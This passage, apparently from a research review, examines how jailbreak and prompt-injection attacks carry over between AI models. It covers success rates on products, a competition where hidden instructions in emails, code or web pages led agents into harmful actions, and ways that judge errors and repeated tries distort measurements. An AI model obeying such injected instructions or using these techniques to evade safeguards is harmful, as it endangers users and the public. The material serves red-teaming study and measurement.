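The counts are probably also too low, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified. At that rate, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold. In biology the judges missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. This may help explain why no product had a universal jailbreak in biology, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert-guided combinations reached the threshold there on an older version of Grok. The heavy filtering of biology requests probably matters more.

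### Which techniques carry over

The random pool works much like a randomised experiment, because each addition, transformation or follow-up appears in some combinations and not in others, regardless of what else they contain. Timm and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of adding each one by subtracting the ASR of the combinations without it from the ASR of those with it.

Some techniques raised the ASR on both Grok and Gemini in all the domains, while the effects of others varied by product or domain. A tester who saves a list of scenarios should therefore record the subject of the requests along with the source model. Differences between domains may come from the filters, though, since a provider can filter biology requests strictly and rely on the model to refuse requests about explosives. The published comparison of techniques covers only Grok and Gemini, so it doesn't show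 which techniques come closest to working on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert-guided pool resembles a scenario prior, but it came from a person's experience instead of a search on a source model. The red-teamer didn't tune it to any product, yet it helped greatly on Grok and Gemini. At the rates in the table, an attacker drawing from the random pool would need on average about 16 tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini. With the expert-guided pool, those averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2. The expert's combinations also tended to work in more domains at once. But they produced no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prior saved effort only on the products where a random search would also have succeeded.

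In the domains where one pool did well against Grok or Gemini, the other usually did too. Across the ten pairs of product and domain, the rank correlation between the pools' average success rates was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert had improved attacks on the same weak points instead of finding new ones. That is plausible, but the correlation compares only domain averages, and two attacks could both do badly in biology and well in chemistry for different reasons. The correlation does suggest that a small random trial on a new target can show a tester which domains are weak before a more intensive search begins.

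Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched against the exact text of public prompts, so they usually kept the mechanism behind a prompt and wrote a new version. "What transfers is the underlying mechanism," they write. The same reasoning is behind carrying over scenarios instead of finished prompts. However, they assumed that the mechanism transfers and didn't test this by comparing the original prompts with the rewritten ones.

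They also excluded every attack that adapts to the target's replies, because running such searches for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. This would rule out PAIR, Tree-Attack and Crescendo. The exclusion matters most for Fable 5, because most of the successes in the earlier study of that model and Opus 4.8 came from adaptive searches. Including adaptive attacks might also change the ranking of products. When Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks over several turns, the two methods ranked the models differently.

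### From one version to the next

FAR.AI found that ten of the expert-guided combinations were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

These are totals, so they don't show whether the same combinations worked on both versions. But 385 of the 500 in the expert-guided set were universal on Grok 4.5, so at most 115 can have been universal on Grok 4.3 and then lost that status. The improvement in biology may have come from a new filter, new safety training or both. Comparing the share of plain requests blocked on each version would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Timm and colleagues give that share only for Grok 4.5.

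An exact prompt can also keep working after a model is updated. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through its developer's own service. The model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2. The unchanged jailbreak worked on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.

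This is a clear case of word-for-word transfer, and it contradicts the expectation that public prompts soon stop working. Whether a prompt gets patched evidently depends on the provider. The transfer is weaker evidence that the two versions share a particular weakness, because two other attacks, which FAR.AI developed itself, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. An old attack's success shows little more than that the new model is easy to attack when almost any attack works on it.

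DeepSeek can still fix its own service but not the copies people have already downloaded. UK AISI makes the same point about open-weight models in general, saying that only the provider of a closed model can update its safeguards, control access to it or withdraw it.

### The same prompts on open and closed models

In September 2026, the data company Scale compared six models on requests for help with cyberattacks. The study, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), used 1,849 single-message prompts written by people, with 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The most vulnerable model, which was open-weight, had a violation rate of 44%. Every closed frontier model had a rate below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

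Although the test had no source model, its totals limit the share of prompts that could have carried over from the open-weight model to the closed ones. About 814 prompts worked on the open-weight model, and at most 18 worked on either of the two most resistant closed models. Even if all 18 were among the 814, only about 2% would have carried over. For a closed model on which just under 16% of the prompts worked, the limit would be about 36%.

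A tester who reused these prompts unchanged would mostly fail on the best closed products. The comparison does not show whether the same scenarios would do better in new words, or whether the models or their filters caused the difference. Oathout and colleagues give a figure for only the most vulnerable open-weight model, so 44% is not an average for such models. Some evidence suggests that newer ones are permissive in the same area. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, allow it to help develop software exploits.

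### Attacks from a public competition

The most detailed comparison of which models attacks come from and which they carry over to is from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The competition concerned prompt injection, not refusals. Participants hid instructions in emails, code or web pages to make an AI agent take a harmful action without telling its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

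How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had already succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model and one of the easiest targets, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models.

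Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks that work on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require any two models to share a particular weakness, would produce much the same pattern. Each attack may have one overall strength and each model one level of resistance, and an attack works if its strength is greater. An attack that beats the most resistant model would then beat all the others, while most attacks that beat the least resistant model would fail on the rest.

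Under this explanation, the attacks on Opus 4.5 should always work on the other models, but they didn't. Many attacks also failed when the team repeated them on the source model, so unreliability explains some of the failures to transfer. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made transfer look more common than it is.

Either way, this is discouraging for testers who start with open-weight models that are easy to attack, because attacks from those models were the least likely to work on the most resistant closed models. The pattern is consistent with *TROJail*'s conclusion about training against harder targets, but not with the results from Peng and colleagues' lists of scenarios.

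The competition also produced something close to a transferable scenario. A group of 63 attacks, all from one participant, presented the conversation as a simulated environment and differed by only a few words. Together they succeeded on 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. The count includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often the framing failed.

In the rerun, the full set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more resistant, but the comparison favours it because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition.

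These transfer figures describe models from 2025, although Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt gets past a product's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Among models released in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological requests on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. In a public challenge that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

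Gray Swan takes the attacks for its tests from its competitions, so a low success rate against a new model may partly mean that attacks developed on older models no longer work. The overall rates don't distinguish this from greater resistance to new attacks. To tell the two apart, Gray Swan would have to break down the results by the model each attack came from, as Dziemian and colleagues did.

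## How transfer should be measured: studies of judges, sampling and comparison

A success rate depends on the model, but also on the judge, the number of tries and chance variation in the sample. Any of these last three can make transfer seem to happen when it hasn't, or hide real transfer.

### Non-refusal is not harmful help

A judge model's errors can nearly double the measured rate of non-refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the judge labelled 52.8% of replies to jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, averaged over its 150 models. Two of the researchers then labelled 400 replies by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge caught 97.7% of the real non-refusals, but nearly half of the replies it flagged were false alarms. Correcting for these cut the average to 27.8%.

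Even the lower figure includes replies that go along with the request but contain nothing harmful, so it isn't a rate of harmful help. People find it hard to tell refusals from harmless compliance too. The two researchers disagreed 28 times about which of these a reply was, and in 27 of those cases the same researcher had called it a refusal.

The judge was also less accurate on jailbreaks. In an earlier audit of 1,200 replies, it agreed with the researchers on about 84% of replies to jailbreak prompts and 90.5% to 93.6% of replies to plain ones. A scenario could therefore seem to weaken refusals just because it makes them harder for the judge to recognise.

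Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this. If α is the true success rate, the ASR that a tester should expect is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In one example, two models both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the second, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives a measured ASR of 60%.

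In the audit of 400 replies, the TPR was 97.7% and the FPR works out at about 37%. If a judge has these error rates both with and without a scenario, a true gain of 10 points will be measured as about 6, because the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by TPR − FPR. If the error rates differ, the judge can report a gain when there is none. Suppose a model refuses every request, but the judge wrongly counts 10% of its refusals to plain requests as successful attacks, and 37% of its refusals to requests in a scenario. The scenario will seem to raise the ASR by 27 points.

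A tester who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true success rate with α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), where ASR is the measured success rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. The tester needs hand-labelled replies from each target model, with and without scenarios. A correction from one model can be badly wrong for another. With the judge in the audit, a model that really answers only 5% of requests would appear to answer about 40%, and only about one in eight of the flagged successes would be real.

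### Scoring what a reply contains

StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, helped to shift attention from whether a model refuses to whether its reply is any use. Its judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the score as

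(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.63, and one rated 2 and 3 scores 0.38. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success.

The study tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests and three judges. The judges were a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's preferences between replies, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for four of the attacks.

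| Attack | Phrase rule | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase rule and last under the StrongREJECT-style judge. Many of its apparent successes were misunderstandings. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

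The classifier passed none of DeepInception's replies, so it isn't simply more lenient than the StrongREJECT-style judge. Other fictional scenarios could cause the same kind of disagreement. Without hand labels for each reply, the experiment can't show which judge was right.

A judge has less to interpret if it is given a list of what a harmful answer to each request would contain. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, wrote a checklist for each of their 200 requests, listing the things and steps a useful answer would need. The checklists average 4.3 items. The judge only decides which items appear in the reply, and the reply's score is the share that do. The ASR is the average of these scores, so 30% could mean three complete answers out of ten or ten answers that are each 30% complete.

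Several methods had reported success rates above 90% on earlier tests, but the best of the ten tried here averaged about 30%. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that changing the judge model mattered much less than with earlier scoring methods, with at least 76% lower variance between judges.

The checklists also reduced false positives. Huang and colleagues collected replies that had failed in obvious ways, such as garbled text or a restatement of the question. Depending on the kind of failure, checklist scoring counted 4% to 9% of them as successes, compared with 11% to 39% for StrongREJECT and 8% to 88% for a rule that looks for refusal phrases. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the failures.

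Earlier model judges also made the opposite mistake, sometimes marking PAIR's replies as harmless because they included safety disclaimers, and DeepInception's because the harmful part was buried in a story. A checklist should help with both, although it can't show whether an answer containing all the right items would work.

Huang and colleagues report an ASR of 15.2% for PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B, while Peng and colleagues report 82.7% for the same attack on the same model and nearly the same requests. Scoring probably explains much of this gap. Peng and colleagues' figure is consistent with a yes-or-no verdict on each request, with no partial scores. The two teams may also have used different attacker models and budgets, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of scoring alone.

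### Judges that refuse, and judges that agree by chance

Judge models have usually been through safety training. *ADVERSA* (2026) points out that such a judge may refuse to grade a harmful reply, or score it too low. The paper uses three judges so that these cases show up as disagreements. Huang and colleagues dealt with the same problem by choosing judge models with looser safety limits.

Agreement between judges can be misleading, though. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, used three judges and a fourth to settle disagreements. Each pair of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the replies, but they would have agreed about as often by chance, because each of them marked nearly every reply as a failure by the target. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

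κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

For one pair of judges, the observed agreement (P_o) was 0.867 and the agreement expected by chance (P_e) was 0.873, so kappa was −0.05. This doesn't prove the judges were poor, because they had so few passes to agree on.

The experiment used only 45 prompts and concerned ordinary mistakes rather than refusals, but the same problem arises when a target model refuses nearly everything. If two judges each marked a random 5% of replies as successes, they would agree 90.5% of the time.

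A second judge is most useful for finding the replies that people should read. In the audit of 1,200 replies, two judge models were right 91% to 95% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, the main judge was right only about 40% of the time. People should also read a sample of the replies on which the judges agree, because two models can make the same mistake.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

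A model may stop refusing but give a worse answer than it otherwise could. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice biology benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning and have known answers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result.

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. Accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus. Averaged over the models, the loss was greater on a test that needs a lot of reasoning (21.8%) than on one that mostly needs recall (12.0%).

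Nineteen of the jailbreaks were ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. The others included role play, which is closer to a scenario. Performance losses from role play and injected instructions dropped sharply after Haiku 4.5 and stayed below 10% on the more capable models, so a capable model in an elaborate scenario may still give useful answers. Losses may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 had an average performance loss of 40%.

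Comparing a small source model with a large target is harder if the source gives more useless answers. Suppose a scenario gets both models to attempt 40% of harmful requests, but 33% of the source's answers are too poor to be useful, compared with 8% of the target's. A judge that looks for useful content would give attack success rates of about 27% for the source and 37% for the target. The scenario would seem to work better on the target, even though it had overcome refusals equally often in both models. Testers can check for this as Zhu and colleagues did, by putting harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same scenario.

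### How much could be chance

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of 200 requests. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates, measured on separate sets of requests, is 4.0 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation only when a difference is at least about twice its standard error, so a gain of less than 8 points would be weak evidence.

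Using the same requests in both tests helps because hard requests tend to fail in both and easy ones tend to succeed in both. Here is an invented example with 200 requests.

| | Succeeds with the scenario | Fails with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 28 | 12 |
| Fails without it | 24 | 136 |

The ASR is 20% without the scenario and 26% with it. If these rates came from separate sets of requests, the standard error of the 6-point gain would be 4.2 points. With paired requests, it depends on the shares that succeed only with the scenario (b = 0.12) and only without it (c = 0.06):

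standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / 200] = 3.0 points.

Here, pairing helps as much as doubling the number of requests, and it takes no extra work if the tester saves the result for each request. It helps less when a model's replies to the same prompt vary a lot.

Repeating each request also reduces error, but only up to a point. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between requests, running each request three times lowers the standard error of a 20% rate from 2.8 points to 2.3, and further runs could not lower it below 2.0.

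Peng and colleagues' closed-model figures probably each come from a single run on 200 requests. If so, and if standard errors are calculated without pairing results by request, eight of the 18 changes from the plain attack are more than two standard errors from zero. Seven of these are gains and one is a loss. Chance alone would produce about one such change. The remaining ten changes could be due to chance. The gain of 27.5 points on GPT-5 is very unlikely to be, since it is six standard errors from zero.

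Picking the best of several lists after seeing the results biases its measured rate upward. If three equally good lists each have a standard error of 2.8 points, the highest measured rate will be, on average, 2.4 points above the true rate.

Testing more requests can't make up for having few source models. With PAIR on GPT-5, the gains from the three open-weight models' lists differed so much that their average of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 12 points, if the three models are treated as a sample of all those a tester might have used. Testing each list on 10,000 requests would hardly reduce that error.

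### Repeated tries

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both attacks had the same number of tries, because a 5% chance of success per try becomes 64% over 20 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which the number of tries differed. An attack that varied the model's settings had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for optimised suffixes, but it had 392 tries per request and the suffix attack had one. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes 98%.

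They set two requirements for comparing success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity under comparable conditions, and both must measure it accurately. Comparing 392 tries with a single try fails the first requirement. Using a judge with uneven errors fails the second, as does using requests that aren't really harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. If many models answer a question like that, it isn't evidence that they share a weakness.

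Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed a rewriting attack up to 25 tries and DeepInception one, the rewriting attack scored 64% on Vicuna and DeepInception scored 32%. When they allowed each up to five tries, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

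Plain requests used as a baseline need as many tries as the attack they are compared with. Without a jailbreak, Llama 2 7B answered none of Nguyen and colleagues' 50 requests when each was tried once. When each was tried 100 times, it answered 50% of them according to the StrongREJECT-style judge, about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers, and 100% according to the phrase rule.

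The phrase rule did so badly partly because false alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals as answers, a model that always refuses will still seem to have answered 33% of requests after 20 tries at each.

The rise from 5% to 64% also assumes that every request has the same chance of success on each try. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the figure is still 5% after 20 tries. It is better to report the success rate after one, five and 20 tries than to choose a single number of tries.

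### A sound test of transfer

A good test would run the same attack on the same target in four ways:

- with no scenario;
- with scenarios that a language model made up;
- with scenarios found on the target itself;
- with scenarios found on other models.

Peng and colleagues had the first three on open-weight models, but on closed models they had no scenarios found on the target itself. Without such scenarios, a tester can't tell how many there were to find. Finding them on a closed model takes trial and error, which can be expensive, but even a small search gives a useful comparison.

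Suppose the four success rates are 20%, 26%, 41% and 35%, in the order of the list. Using any scenario at all gives 6 points. Scenarios found on the target add another 15 points, and those found on other models add 9, so about 60% of the benefit of searching carries over:

share carried over = (35 − 26) / (41 − 26) = 0.6.

With 200 unpaired requests, the 9-point gain has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or close to one. Cutting the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,050 requests, or roughly half as many if pairing helps as much as in the earlier example.

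The attacker model and query budget should be the same in all four cases. The tester should separately report the queries used to find scenarios on the target, since these give the list found there an advantage. The tester should also divide the requests into three groups: one for finding scenarios, one for choosing settings such as list length, and one for the final test. Otherwise a list may do well only because the tester fitted it to the test requests.

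The source models should come from several families and, where possible, include separately trained versions of the same model. The tester should publish the results for every combination of source and target model, including unfavorable results.

Testers should target a fixed, dated version of the model, as Huang and colleagues did in their tests on closed models. If the provider doesn't offer one, testers can run all four versions of the attack in random order over the same days, so that an unannounced update affects them equally.

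The tester should also record whether a filter blocked the prompt, the model refused, the model gave a harmless reply or a harmful one, or a filter stopped the reply partway through. If the provider doesn't reveal which happened, the result applies only to the whole product.

The judge that grades the results should be different from the one that guided the search, because a search tends to find replies that its own judge overrates. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the model behind their StrongREJECT-style judge also helped to build two of the attacks.

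### Adding legitimate requests

In some contexts, a model is right to refuse less often. A software engineer who describes a security flaw and asks how to fix it should get more help than someone who asks how to exploit it. A test that uses only harmful requests can't distinguish a context that misleads the model from one that helps it recognise a legitimate purpose.

Each harmful request therefore needs a legitimate partner on the same subject, in similar words. Huang and colleagues wrote "benign twins" of some requests to help them draft checklists, and a tester could use the same idea to measure refusals. Suppose a model answers the following shares of each kind of request:

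| | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 5% | 60% |
| Scenario A | 30% | 62% |
| Scenario B | 6% | 90% |
| Scenario C | 30% | 90% |

Scenario A exposes a weakness, because almost all the extra answers are to harmful requests. Scenario B mostly corrects needless refusals. Scenario C makes the model refuse less in general, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the extra answers could do.

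The hardest cases are requests that an honest or a dishonest person could make in the same words, when the model can't check who is asking. GuidedBench avoids these cases by leaving out requests whose answers would also serve an innocent purpose without any changes. This makes grading easier but excludes many of the requests for which context should matter most. For these requests, the judge should consider whether the reply would be acceptable to give to anyone who claimed the same purpose.

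### Reading the results

Real results will often have more than one cause, but the following patterns point mainly to one.

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios from several other models beat made-up ones and do nearly as well as the target's own | A shared weakness | Write new prompts around the same scenarios |
| Made-up scenarios help as much as any others | Generic help to the attack | Give the plain attack more tries |
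| The target's own scenarios help, but those from other models do no better than made-up ones | A weakness specific to the target | Add more source models |
| A more capable attacker model raises the ASR by about as much without scenarios as with them | A stronger attacker | Send the same fixed prompts to each target |
| The ASR is already high without a scenario | A weak target | Allow fewer tries or use harder requests |
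| The model complies more often, but the ASR stays low and the log shows more blocks | A filter | Report the model's replies and the blocks separately |
| Non-refusals rise, but harmful help doesn't | Empty answers or a loss of ability | Ask harmless questions in the same scenario |
| The model answers more legitimate requests but no more harmful ones | A context that shows a proper purpose | Have people read a sample of the replies |
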